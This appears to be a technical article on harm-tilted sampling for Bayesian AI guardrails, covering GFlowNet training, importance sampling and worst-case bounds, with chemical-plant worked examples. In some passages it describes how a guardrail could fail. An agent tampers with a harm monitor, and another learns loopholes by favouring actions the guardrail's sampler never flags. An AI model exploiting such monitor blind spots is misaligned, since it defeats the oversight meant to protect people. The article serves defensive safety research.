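# Harm-tilted target distributions for training amortized hypothesis samplers

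## Why a safety guardrail needs to sample harmful explanations

A harm-tilted target distribution is a probability distribution over competing explanations of some data. It gives an explanation more weight the more plausible the explanation is and the more harm a proposed action would do if the explanation were true. It is used to train a sampler, a neural network that draws explanations at random for a Bayesian guardrail to examine. The guardrail is a safety program that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. "Harm-tilted" is a descriptive label, and related work in statistics and machine learning uses several others. The idea draws on Bayesian statistics and on the safety research of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and co-president of the nonprofit LawZero.

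The guardrail does not have a single correct model of the world to consult, so it works with many hypotheses. A hypothesis, written θ, is a candidate explanation of the data that also predicts what an action would cause. Its posterior, p(θ), is its plausibility given the data. The posterior is proportional to the prior (how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand) times the likelihood (how probable the hypothesis made the data). For a given action, the harm score h(θ) is the probability of some specified harm if θ is true. The simplest guardrail takes the average harm score, with each hypothesis counting in proportion to its posterior:

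estimated harm = Σ p(θ) h(θ), summed over all hypotheses θ

It blocks the action when this number exceeds a threshold, C.

Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to heat a storage tank to 90 °C. The plant's records cover two hundred earlier heatings, none above 60 °C and none with an accident. Under hypothesis A, the liquid is stable at any temperature the plant can reach, and the chance of an explosion is 0.001. Under hypothesis B, the liquid decomposes violently above 80 °C, and the chance is 0.9. Both hypotheses fit the records equally well, because their predictions differ only at temperatures nobody has tried. If their priors are also equal, the estimated harm is about 0.45, and the guardrail blocks the action at any reasonable threshold. If the priors instead favour A by 99 to 1, the estimate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.01, and nine tenths of it comes from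 B. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.005 would still block the heating, but if it left B out of the sum, the estimate would fall to 0.001 and it would allow the heating.

More records of the same kind would not settle which hypothesis is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the posterior converges on the true hypothesis as independent observations accumulate, but only if the hypotheses predict different observations. The paper also describes two hypotheses that can fail this condition. Under one, a harm flag goes up when harm occurs; under the other, it goes up when a monitoring system records harm. While the monitoring system works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. If an agent tampers with the system, the new data favour the wrong hypothesis.

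The same paper compares the average to a vote in a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. The vote gives the right answer about harm if the majority agrees with the correct member, but it can approve a dangerous action if the correct member is in the minority. The paper therefore also considers stricter rules that look for a cautious but still plausible theory. All of these rules, strict or lenient, need the committee to include a theory that predicts the harm.

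### Why the hypotheses cannot be listed

A guardrail can consider every hypothesis if the world is small enough. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues built such a world, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the reward, and a reward above a set level counts as an explosion, which kills the agent and ends the episode. There are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible strings, so the program can compute the posterior of every hypothesis exactly. Over 10,000 episodes, the averaging guardrail prevented all deaths when its threshold was low. At higher thresholds the agent died often, and it generally earned less than under a guardrail with access to the true string. The deaths are partly due to risk accumulating over the episode, since a 10 percent risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93 percent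 chance of dying. Guardrails for long sequences of actions therefore need strict thresholds, and under a stricter threshold a single dangerous hypothesis can decide the outcome with a smaller posterior.

Realistic hypotheses are far more numerous. They are often written as causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. Three variables allow 25 such graphs, but ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, too many for any computer to score individually before every action an agent takes.

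The systems envisioned for this job use a still larger space. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model generates causal theories, in natural or formal language, from observations, and its inference machine uses those theories to give the probability of an answer to a question. One of its three intended uses is as a guardrail for other AI systems. The short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanatory hypotheses, and to use these to bound the risk of worst-case outcomes. The longer-term plan is to train the inference machine from scratch on a Bayesian objective. The guardrail would stop an action if any plausible interpretation of the safety specification gave too high a probability of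 a violation, which is more cautious than using a plain average. This rule depends even more on the search, since overlooking one interpretation can change the decision.

LawZero has since developed the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and the probability of harm if it withholds the answer. The guardrail compares them in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) and withholds the answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. This assumes that doing nothing is the safe default, and the paper leaves cases where inaction is itself risky to separate analysis.

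The Predictor can answer in a single pass. For harder questions, it can use a second network, the Explainer, which generates a small set of statements that might be relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are to be true, and the system averages over several sets. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues introduce the Explainer because the exact sum over all possible statements is intractable.

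The Explainer is an amortized sampler, a network that engineers train once and then use to draw hypotheses quickly, without a fresh search for every query. The older alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, explores the space of hypotheses in small random steps and has to repeat much of that work for each new problem. Speed matters because a guardrail needs its answer before the agent acts. In 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues named amortized inference as a plausible answer to the open problem of estimating posteriors efficiently. However, the quality of the samples then depends on training, because an amortized sampler can't keep searching for hypotheses it hasn't learned to produce.

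*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) argues that the Explainer, which generates hypotheses, does not need to be as neutral as the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, because a neutral Predictor can reject a misleading argument. This seems right for bad hypotheses that the Explainer proposes. The argument is weaker for good hypotheses that the Explainer omits, because the Predictor cannot evaluate a hypothesis it never receives. The Predictor's direct answer may still reflect the danger, but direct answers are not always good enough, which is why the system has an Explainer.

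LawZero's formal safety results do not close this gap. They address a Predictor that develops hidden goals and underestimates harm in a coordinated way over many queries. The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or compute, as does LawZero's public announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). If a sampler fails once to propose hypothesis B, that is a mistake of this kind. The system is also unfinished. LawZero expects it to provide guardrails for AI agents, but Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

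### How a GFlowNet draws a hypothesis

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is an amortized sampler introduced by Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues in 2021. It builds objects step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a numerical reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* names GFlowNets as a possible basis for the inference machine. The 2026 safety case specifies what the Explainer must do but leaves the training method open. It does cite earlier work with GFlowNets, including Edward Hu and colleagues (2024) on language models and Tristan Deleu and colleagues (2022) on learning causal graphs.

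Suppose each hypothesis about the chemical plant is a causal graph over temperature, pressure, decomposition and explosion. The GFlowNet starts with no arrows. At each step, it either adds one arrow that doesn't create a loop or stops. The unfinished graphs are partial objects, or states, and the sequence of states from the empty graph to the finished one is a trajectory.

The forward policy, P_F, gives the probability of each permitted next step from the current state. The neural network computes these probabilities, and the program picks a step at random according to them. The program draws a hypothesis by repeating this until it picks "stop". The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

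A graph with three arrows can be built in six different orders, so six trajectories end in the same hypothesis, and the probability of sampling it is the sum of their probabilities. With twenty arrows there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, too many to sum over. The backward policy, P_B, avoids this sum. Given a graph, it assigns each arrow a probability of being the one added last, which in effect divides the reward of a finished hypothesis among the trajectories that lead to it. Designers can fix P_B in advance, for instance by giving every arrow the same probability, or train it together with the forward policy.

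For a sampler of the plain posterior, the reward R(θ) is the prior times the likelihood, which is easy to compute for a single hypothesis. Getting the posterior itself requires dividing R(θ) by Z, the total of R over all hypotheses, which is intractable. A GFlowNet learns an estimate of log Z along with the sampler.

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from its goal and that training reduces. The trajectory balance loss for a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ ending in hypothesis θ is

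loss = ( log Z + Σ log P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) − log R(θ) − Σ log P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ) )²

Here log Z is the current estimate of the log of the total reward. The first sum adds the log-probabilities of all the forward steps, including the final stop. The term log R(θ) is the log of the finished hypothesis's reward, and the second sum adds the log-probabilities of the same steps in reverse. The loss is zero when

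Z × P_F(trajectory) = R(θ) × P_B(trajectory)

If the equation holds for every trajectory, it also holds when summed over all the trajectories that end in θ. The right side then equals R(θ), because the backward probabilities sum to 1. The left side equals Z times the total probability of drawing θ. The sampler therefore draws θ with probability R(θ)/Z, which is the posterior.

If the total reward is 10 and a hypothesis with two arrows has a reward of 6, the sampler should draw that hypothesis 60 percent of the time. The two arrows can be added in either order, and a uniform backward policy gives each order a probability of 0.5. The equation then requires 10 × P_F = 6 × 0.5, so each order should have a forward probability of 0.3, for a total of 0.6. If the network gives one order a probability of only 0.03, the difference of logs is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and the loss on that trajectory is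 the square of this, about 5.3. Training then makes the steps on that trajectory more probable.

*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) cites the result that, for any fixed backward policy, the loss has a single global minimum, and the forward policy at that minimum samples from the target distribution.

Two earlier losses for these networks, flow matching and detailed balance, compare only neighbouring states. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) explains that such losses can take many updates, over many trajectories, to carry a correction from the finished object back to the early steps. *Trajectory balance* (Malkin et al., 2022) introduced the trajectory balance loss for this reason, and the problem it describes closely matches the guardrail's case. When training first finds a high-reward state far from the start, a local loss changes the steps near that state, and the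 sampler has to return to that area before the change can move further back. Trajectory balance adjusts all the steps at once, but it depends on long sampled trajectories, which can make the training signal noisier. In a broad set of experiments, Malkin and colleagues found it faster and better than the two earlier losses.

A loss of this type helps a lot with a dangerous hypothesis that the sampler rarely finds during training, but only if the sampler does find it.

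### Rarely drawn modes and unlearned modes

Hypotheses tend to cluster. Hypothesis B, for example, has many variants, in which decomposition starts at 78 °C or 83 °C, or the explosion is somewhat larger or smaller. A mode is a region of hypotheses that holds much more probability than its surroundings, and a catastrophic mode is one whose hypotheses give the action a high harm score. A sampler can miss a catastrophic mode in two ways, which need different remedies.

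The first can happen even to a perfect sampler, because the target itself gives B a small share. If B's mode has a posterior of 0.01, a sampler that has learned the posterior exactly will draw from it once in 100 draws on average. A guardrail that bases its estimate on 100 draws will get none from B about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and it will then estimate the harm at 0.001 and allow the heating. It needs about 300 draws for a 95 percent chance of at least one from B. For a mode with a posterior of 0.0001, it needs about 30,000, and it must evaluate the harm for each draw before every action.

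One can therefore change the target. If the reward is the posterior times the harm score, B's share of the draws rises from 1 percent to about 90, and a handful of draws will almost certainly include it. (The guardrail must then correct for the altered odds before it computes an average.)

The second failure is in the sampler. Training usually computes the loss on trajectories drawn by the network, so a hypothesis that is never drawn doesn't affect the loss. Suppose again that A and B have rewards of 99 and 1, and for simplicity that a single trajectory leads to each. Early in training, the network starts drawing A almost every time and estimates Z as 99. The loss on A's trajectory is then log 99 + log 1 − log 99 − log 1, which is zero. Nothing in the training record shows that the true total is 100 or that the sampler is missing a mode.

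A harm-tilted reward does not fix this. The rewards become 0.099 for A and 0.9 for B, so B should make up 90 percent of the draws. But the network keeps drawing A, its estimate of Z changes to 0.099, and its loss is again zero on every sample it trains on.

A sampler can fail to learn a hypothesis even when it gives that hypothesis a nonzero probability. If the network in the original example gives B a probability of one in a billion, one visit to B would produce a loss of about 260 and a strong push in the right direction, but that visit takes a billion draws on average. The obstacle is almost entirely the wait for the visit rather than the size of the reward. The direct remedy is to train on hypotheses that come from somewhere other than the sampler's current distribution.

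Changing the target may still help a little, indirectly, with modes the sampler hasn't learned. As Malkin and colleagues point out in interpreting their own results, a neural network shares its parameters across states. A higher reward for mildly dangerous hypotheses that the sampler does visit could therefore shift its early steps towards more dangerous ones nearby. Whether this happens depends on the network and on how far apart the modes are, and there is no reason to expect it if B resembles nothing the sampler produces.

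The two failures look the same from outside, because in both cases the guardrail samples no hypothesis under which the tank explodes and reports a low risk. A much larger sample will expose a mode that is merely rare, but usually not one that the sampler has never learned. The missing mode may also matter more in use than its posterior probability suggests. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list among their open problems the possibility that the agent proposing the actions has learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent rewarded in training for getting actions approved would tend to drift towards actions that look safe to the guardrail, and some of those will look safe only because the guardrail never samples the hypothesis under which they are catastrophic.

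## Why plausibility is multiplied by harm

The harm-tilted target is the distribution

q(θ) = p(θ) h(θ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(θ) h(θ), summed over all hypotheses θ

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Z is also the posterior average of the harm score, the number that the simplest guardrail compares with its threshold. The ratio of q to p is h(θ)/Z, so a hypothesis ten times as harmful as the average gets ten times its posterior share of the draws. A hypothesis with a harm score of zero gets no draws, however plausible it is.

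When the harm score is a probability, q is, by Bayes' rule, the posterior of θ given the data and the supposition that the action has caused harm. Drawing from q therefore means supposing that the action has caused harm and looking for the most likely reasons. Bengio proposed sampling from this distribution in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024). He compared it to the way people sometimes hesitate before acting because a plausible disaster comes to mind.

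Several arguments lead to this product, and they support different uses of it. To distinguish the arguments, suppose a guardrail has five hypotheses about heating a second tank, newly labelled A to E. The last two columns of the table give the number of draws needed for a 95 percent chance of drawing the hypothesis at least once.

| Hypothesis | Posterior p | Harm score h | p × h | Tilted share q | Posterior draws | Tilted draws |
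|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 5.9% | 2 | 50 |
| B | 0.080 | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 5.2% | 36 | 56 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.6 | 0.0090 | 58.8% | 199 | 4 |
| D | 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.0036 | 23.5% | 748 | 12 |
| E | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.0010 | 6.5% | 2,995 | 45 |

The products sum to Z = 0.0153. Tilting cuts the wait for D from 748 draws to 12, but it lengthens the wait for hypothesis A, which is probably true.

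The frequencies of tilted samples are not probabilities unless they are corrected. About 89 percent of the tilted draws are C, D or E, whose posteriors total only 2 percent. A guardrail that averaged the harm scores of its tilted draws would estimate the risk at about 0.63, which is 41 times the correct value of 0.0153.

### A bound on the true harm

One argument for the product concerns the worst plausible case rather than the average. Let θ* be the true hypothesis, which nobody knows, and let θ′ be the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm score. Since no product is larger, p(θ*) h(θ*) ≤ p(θ′) h(θ′). Dividing both sides by p(θ*) gives

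h(θ*) ≤ h(θ′) × p(θ′) / p(θ*)

If the truth is at least as plausible as θ′, the last ratio is at most 1, and the true harm is at most h(θ′). A guardrail can then block the action whenever h(θ′) exceeds a threshold, even when the true hypothesis is unknown.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues derive this condition from their result that the posterior converges on the truth when observations are independent and the hypotheses make different predictions. They also assume that the set of hypotheses is finite or countably infinite and includes the true one with a nonzero prior. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the true hypothesis eventually has the highest posterior and keeps it, and from then on h(θ′) is a valid upper bound.

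The theorem does not specify when this happens. In the example, the bound holds if A, B or C is true. If D is true, θ′ is still C, and the guardrail outputs 0.6 when the real probability of harm is 0.9. The inequality is still correct, but C is 3.75 times as plausible as D, so the right-hand side is 2.25, which is too large to constrain a probability. The bound also fails if E is true. Under the guardrail's posterior, the probability that D or E is true is 0.5 percent.

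More data can fix this. D becomes the maximiser, and the bound becomes exact, once D's posterior exceeds two thirds of C's. For that, the ratio of D's posterior to C's must rise 2.5-fold. Each observation raises the logarithm of this ratio, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This takes about 92 observations if the divergence is 0.01, but no amount of data is enough if the divergence is zero, as it was for the two hypotheses about the first tank.

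The assumption that the prior gives the truth a positive probability matters too. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two hypotheses, one giving heads a probability above one half and the other giving tails that same probability. The truth has a prior of zero, so the posterior keeps swinging between the two hypotheses, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each infinitely often.

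### Data that depend on the agent

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so a guardrail's data are seldom independent. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues start from the fact that the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior does not rise on average as data arrive. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. They compare the reciprocal to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had a probability above δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, buying the stock and waiting for that rise would make money on average.

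Combined with the earlier inequality, this gives a bound that holds at every time step at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

h(θ*) ≤ largest p(θ) h(θ) / (δ × prior of θ*)

The bound is often too loose to use. For example, if D is true and had a prior of 0.02, and the designer accepts a 10 percent chance of failure, the right-hand side is 0.009/0.002, or 4.5.

The authors therefore prefer a different rule for dependent data. They rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm score in this set. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the set contains the true hypothesis at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, α = 0.01 keeps A, B and C and gives an estimate of 0.6. With the same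 prior and failure rate as before, α must be below 0.002 for this guarantee. Setting α = 0.0015 adds D to the set and raises the estimate to 0.9.

This weakens the case for multiplying plausibility by harm, because the preferred rule uses plausibility only to decide which hypotheses to admit and harm only to choose among them. The tilted target could still help with the search. The authors show in their proof that the set contains every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α, and that the truth is among these with the stated probability. A guardrail could therefore draw from q, discard hypotheses with a posterior below α and take the highest remaining harm score. It would usually find D within a dozen draws. The authors warn that approximating their set is much harder than approximating the posterior, and they do not test a shortcut like this.

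### What the bandit experiment shows

Bengio and colleagues also tested these cautious rules in the ten-option world with 1,024 possible hidden strings. They set the explosion limit at the average reward they expected from the best option in a typical episode, to imitate cases in which what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so an option whose average reward equals the limit explodes half the time. If a guardrail rejects all ten options, the episode ends.

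The guardrail that maximises p × h was very conservative, even though the experiment breaks two of its assumptions. The agent's choices make the data dependent, and different strings can predict the same rewards. This guardrail behaved much like the set-based guardrail with α close to 0, which rejected almost every action and so had few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, the set-based guardrail rarely rejected anything and the agent often died. With intermediate values, it did about as well as the plain average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

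The authors also measured how often the set-based estimate was at least as high as the true harm probability, using 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose actions at random and no explosion or guardrail interrupted it. Each string has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a high enough estimate with probability 1 − 1,024α, which is zero or less once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem required. But when the authors looked only at actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, large values of α usually gave an underestimate. The high overall success rate came from the less dangerous actions, so it is a poor measure of how the estimate performs on the actions a guardrail exists to stop.

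Excessive caution is the opposite risk, and the theory does not limit it. In the five-hypothesis example, A has a 90 percent probability of being true, and if it is, the estimate of 0.6 is 600 times too high. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. The experiment also did not test the sampler, because the program could find the maximum by checking all the strings.

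### From the largest product to samples

In a large hypothesis space, the guardrail must search for the maximum again for each proposed action. Bengio and colleagues suggest amortized sampling for this task too, with a low temperature that concentrates the draws on the best candidates. The tilted target q suits this search because dividing by Z does not change the order of the products, so θ′ is the most probable hypothesis under q. The guardrail can draw several hypotheses, compute the product for each and keep the one with the largest product. In the example, four draws include C about 97 percent of the time.

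Most draws from the tilted distribution can still miss the hypothesis with the highest product of plausibility and harm. Suppose that one hypothesis has a product of 0.009 and a thousand others each have a product of 0.00009. The first hypothesis has 100 times the product of any other, but it gets only 9 percent of the draws because the others together have ten times its weight.

The difference sometimes favours sampling. Suppose the designer splits hypothesis C into ten variants with slightly different decomposition temperatures, each with a posterior of 0.0015 and the same harm score. D now has the largest product, and the guardrail's estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.9 although the evidence hasn't changed. The tilted sampler still draws some version of C 58.8 percent of the time, because its behaviour depends on the total weight of a mode, not on how the designer divides it into hypotheses.

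The rule in Bengio's post would reject an action if any single product p × h exceeded a threshold, whereas the paper's rule compares the threshold with the harm score of the hypothesis with the largest product. With a threshold of 0.01, the post's rule would allow the heating in the example, since the largest product is 0.009. The paper's rule would block it, since C's harm score is 0.6, and so would a rule based on the plain average, which is 0.0153. The plain average is the sum of all the products, so no single product can exceed it, and at the same threshold the post's rule is never stricter than one based on the average.

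Bengio recognises that a failed search is weaker evidence than a proof that no hypothesis exceeds the threshold. He would accept either the proof, which his collaborator David Dalrymple favours, or a search so good that finding nothing inspires confidence. He also argues that missing a hypothesis is worse than including a spurious one, because it can make the guardrail confidently wrong about harm rather than too cautious. This supports devoting more of the search to harmful hypotheses, but it does not by itself show that multiplying plausibility by harm is the right way to do so.

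In a later post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that more computation can bring an estimated posterior closer to the exact one without any new data. This helps when a guardrail's designers can't safely collect accident data. But even an exact posterior can rank C above D, as in the example, and then the bound for independent data fails no matter how much computation the designers use.

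### The ideal proposal for an average

A guardrail that uses the average harm has a different reason to sample from the product. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution using draws from another, called the proposal. If the proposal is g, the program averages h(θ) p(θ) / g(θ) over draws of θ from g. The ratio p/g corrects for sampling from a tilted distribution g instead of p.

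*Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (Goliński, Wood and Rainforth, 2019) builds on the classical result that the estimate varies least when the proposal is proportional to p(θ) times the absolute value of the quantity being averaged. A harm score is never negative, so the ideal proposal is the harm-tilted target. Replacing g with p × h / Z makes the estimate exactly Z for every draw, so a single draw is enough. For example, the program computes 0.6 × 0.015 / 0.588 = 0.0153 if it draws C, and 0.9 × 0.004 / 0.235 = 0.0153 if it draws D.

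However, the program needs Z to compute the tilted shares, and Z is the number it is trying to find. It usually doesn't know the normalised posterior either, only the prior times the likelihood. The common solution is self-normalisation, which divides the weighted sum of harm scores by the sum of the weights. The best proposal is then proportional to p(θ) |h(θ) − Z| instead of the tilted target. It favours hypotheses whose harm is far from the average in either direction, and always gives half the draws to hypotheses that are less harmful than average. In the example, it would draw A 48 percent of the time, compared with 5.9 percent under q.

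Self-normalised estimates also have a minimum error for a given number of draws, whatever the proposal. In the example, the typical error with 100 draws is at least 0.0027, or 17 percent of Z, compared with 0.0097, or 63 percent, for plain posterior sampling. The best self-normalised method therefore needs about one-thirteenth as many draws for the same error, which is useful but far from getting an exact estimate with one draw.

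Goliński and colleagues avoid the limit by training two samplers. One learns the posterior times the function of interest, and its draws estimate the numerator of the average. The other learns the plain posterior, and its draws estimate the denominator, the posterior's missing normalising constant. If both samplers were perfect, one draw from each would give the exact answer. (A function that takes both signs needs a third sampler, because the method handles its positive and negative parts separately.)

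Their method makes a small change to the usual way of training an amortized sampler. Normally, a program simulates pairs of hidden states and data from the model and trains the network to assign a high probability to the hidden state behind each data set. Goliński and colleagues also multiply each example's contribution to the loss by the value of the function. With a harm score as the function, a simulated world in which the action has a harm probability of 0.9 would count 900 times as much as one in which it has a probability of 0.001. If the function is large only for states that are rare under the prior, few training examples carry any useful weight. In that case, Goliński and colleagues recommend a separate search before training to collect examples in proportion to the prior times the function.

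They tested the method on problems structured like a guardrail's. One was to estimate the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies beyond a distant cutoff. The function is 1 beyond the cutoff and 0 elsewhere, like a harm score that depends only on whether an accident happens. Even in large samples, the sampler trained on the posterior alone typically drew nothing beyond the cutoff, so it estimated the probability as zero. In one dimension, the two-sampler method needed about a thousandth as many draws as the best possible self-normalised estimator. In five dimensions, it still beat the posterior-only sampler by a wide margin but no longer beat the best possible self-normalised estimator, apparently because the networks had learned their targets less accurately.

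In a second test, a simulated oncologist had to use two noisy measurements of a tumour to estimate the expected loss from an invasive treatment. The posterior-only sampler needed about 10,000 draws to match the accuracy the new method reached with two draws.

When Goliński and colleagues used only the sampler tilted by the function and normalised its weights in the usual way, the estimates were far worse than those from the plain posterior. A tilted sampler rarely draws the ordinary hypotheses that hold most of the posterior, so its samples give a poor estimate of their weight. In the five-hypothesis example, six draws from the harm-tilted sampler contain neither A nor B about half the time, and the guardrail would estimate the average harm at 0.6 or more. Drawing half the samples from each of the two networks worked much better and came close to the self-normalised limit in one dimension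 and in the tumour problem.

GFlowNets offer another way to get the same ratio, because each network learns its reward's total during training. Z is the total learned by a harm-tilted network divided by the total learned by a plain posterior network. However, if neither network draws the dangerous hypothesis, as in the earlier two-hypothesis case, the ratio comes out at 0.001, the same falsely reassuring value that the guardrail would have had without tilting.

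The argument from averages is more relevant to the 2026 safety case than the cautious bound is, because Bengio and colleagues use the Explainer's proposals there to compute an average. If the set of proposals is poor, the average will be inaccurate. Bengio and colleagues do not then search for a worst-case theory, which could reveal the error.

### Harmful but close to the posterior

The product also solves an optimisation problem. Suppose a designer wants a distribution r over hypotheses that favours high harm scores but stays close to the posterior, and so maximises

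average of log h(θ) under r − KL(r ‖ p)

The first term rewards harmful hypotheses, and the second penalizes divergence of r from p. The expression simplifies to log Z − KL(r ‖ q). KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the unique maximum is at r = q, the harm-tilted target.

In the example, the plain posterior scores −6.59 because its draws are mostly harmless. Putting all the probability on E, the most harmful hypothesis, scores −6.91 because E is very implausible. Putting it all on C instead scores −4.71, and the tilted target scores −4.18, the highest possible value.

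This trade-off can also be interpreted as a worst-case analysis. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) reviews methods for making decisions with a model known to be only approximately right. One method evaluates an action under the worst distribution within a set KL divergence of the posterior. This is less extreme than assuming the worst possible state of the world, which ignores the evidence about what is plausible. The worst distribution multiplies the posterior by an exponential function of the loss. If the loss is log h, a suitable divergence limit gives exactly p × h. In the example, the tilted target is the worst case among all distributions with a divergence of at most 3.2 from the posterior.

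The weak point of this argument is the logarithm. A designer who cares about the probability of harm would more naturally use h itself as the loss, and the worst case then multiplies the posterior by an exponential of h. With the same weight on the two terms as before, D's share rises only from 0.4 percent to about 1 percent, compared with 23.5 percent under the product. The logarithm treats a rise in risk from 0.001 to 0.01 as equal to a rise from 0.1 to 1. That may be sensible for a search meant to cover risks of very different sizes, but the designer has to defend that assumption separately.

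*Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) points out that when a large data set makes the posterior very concentrated, the distributions within a fixed divergence of it are all nearly the same, so the decision looks robust even if the model is badly wrong. A harm-tilted sampler has a similar problem because it also depends on the posterior. Since h is at most 1, tilting can multiply a hypothesis's share by at most 1/Z, which is about 65 in the example. If a flawed model gives the true hypothesis a posterior of one in a billion, that hypothesis still has a tilted share below one in ten million.

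### Approximations made for a decision

The general idea of fitting an approximation to its use is older than the work on guardrails. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) illustrates it with the operator of a nuclear plant who doesn't know the plant's temperature. Shutting down causes a moderate loss, and running above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior has a large mode at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical point, and the operator must approximate it with a single bell curve. One standard method fits the large mode and ignores the small one. Another matches the posterior's overall mean and spread but still underestimates the chance of a meltdown. Both lead to the wrong decision. A third curve fits the posterior poorly in most places but leads to the right decision, because it was chosen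 to reduce the loss from acting on it.

The example supports paying special attention to catastrophic modes, but the algorithm in the same paper tilts the other way, toward low-loss hypotheses. Its target is the posterior times a utility, which the authors define as a constant M minus the loss, with M large enough to keep the utility positive. The algebra is the same as for the harm-tilted target. With the harm score as the loss and M set to 1.1, D's share in the five-hypothesis example falls from 0.4 percent to 0.07 percent.

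This is reasonable for their purpose, since the algorithm alternates between adjusting the distribution and improving the action. But a guardrail has to judge an action that somebody else has already chosen, and this distribution would direct it to the wrong hypotheses. In Lacoste-Julien and colleagues' small classification experiments, calibrating to the loss improved on a standard method, especially when some mistakes carried larger losses than others. These results are evidence for taking losses into account, but none for multiplying by harm in particular.

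A theory of human judgment comes closer to the harm-tilted target. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) proposes that people imagine outcomes with a frequency proportional to their probability times how extreme their utility is, whether good or bad. In its Russian roulette example, surviving is worth 1 point and dying is worth minus a billion. A person who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would need 51 of them to refuse the game at least 99.99 percent of the time, while a person who also weighted them by extremity would need one. For a one-in-a-million disaster of the same size, 700,000 unweighted samples would miss it about half the time, but a single weighted sample would almost always include it.

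In the roulette example, the correct expected loss is about 167 million points, but an estimate from one weighted sample is nearly always a billion. This happens even with the correction included, because the correction works by comparing the weights of different samples, and here there is only one. The estimate still leads to the right decision, although it is six times too large. That error is tolerable when the danger is overwhelming, but it would make a guardrail block many acceptable actions if the true risk were close to the threshold.

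Lieder and colleagues also tested whether people show the predicted bias. They asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and dropped 22 who failed attention checks. The more extreme an event was, the more people tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159, for example, and slightly underestimated headaches. The pattern fits the theory, but earlier research had linked the same kind of overestimation to media coverage, and the correlation alone can't separate the two explanations.

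## What the harm score measures

The five-hypothesis example took its harm scores as given. In a working guardrail, designers must decide what counts as harm, and a program must compute the score. Both steps affect which hypotheses the sampler draws.

In a 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe one way to compute the probability of harm. The hypothesis gives the probability of each state the action could lead to, and a separate specification gives the probability that each state counts as harmful. The score is the sum, over all the states, of the product of these two probabilities. If hypothesis C implies a 75 percent chance that the tank ruptures, and 80 percent of ruptures injure someone, C's score is 0.6. A language model could supply the specification, though perhaps unreliably.

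The 2026 safety case leaves the choice of event to the designers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system reducing people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Designers could describe the event in ordinary language, and the posterior would assign probabilities to its possible meanings. Suppose "harm" certainly includes injuries from an accident and has a 10 percent chance of also including illness from fumes. Hypothesis B makes this illness 80 percent likely. B then splits into two hypotheses, one for each meaning of "harm". The one with the broader meaning has a posterior of 0.008, which multiplied by the 80 percent chance of harm gives 0.0064. It would get about 30 percent of the tilted draws, whereas B as a whole got 5 percent before the split.

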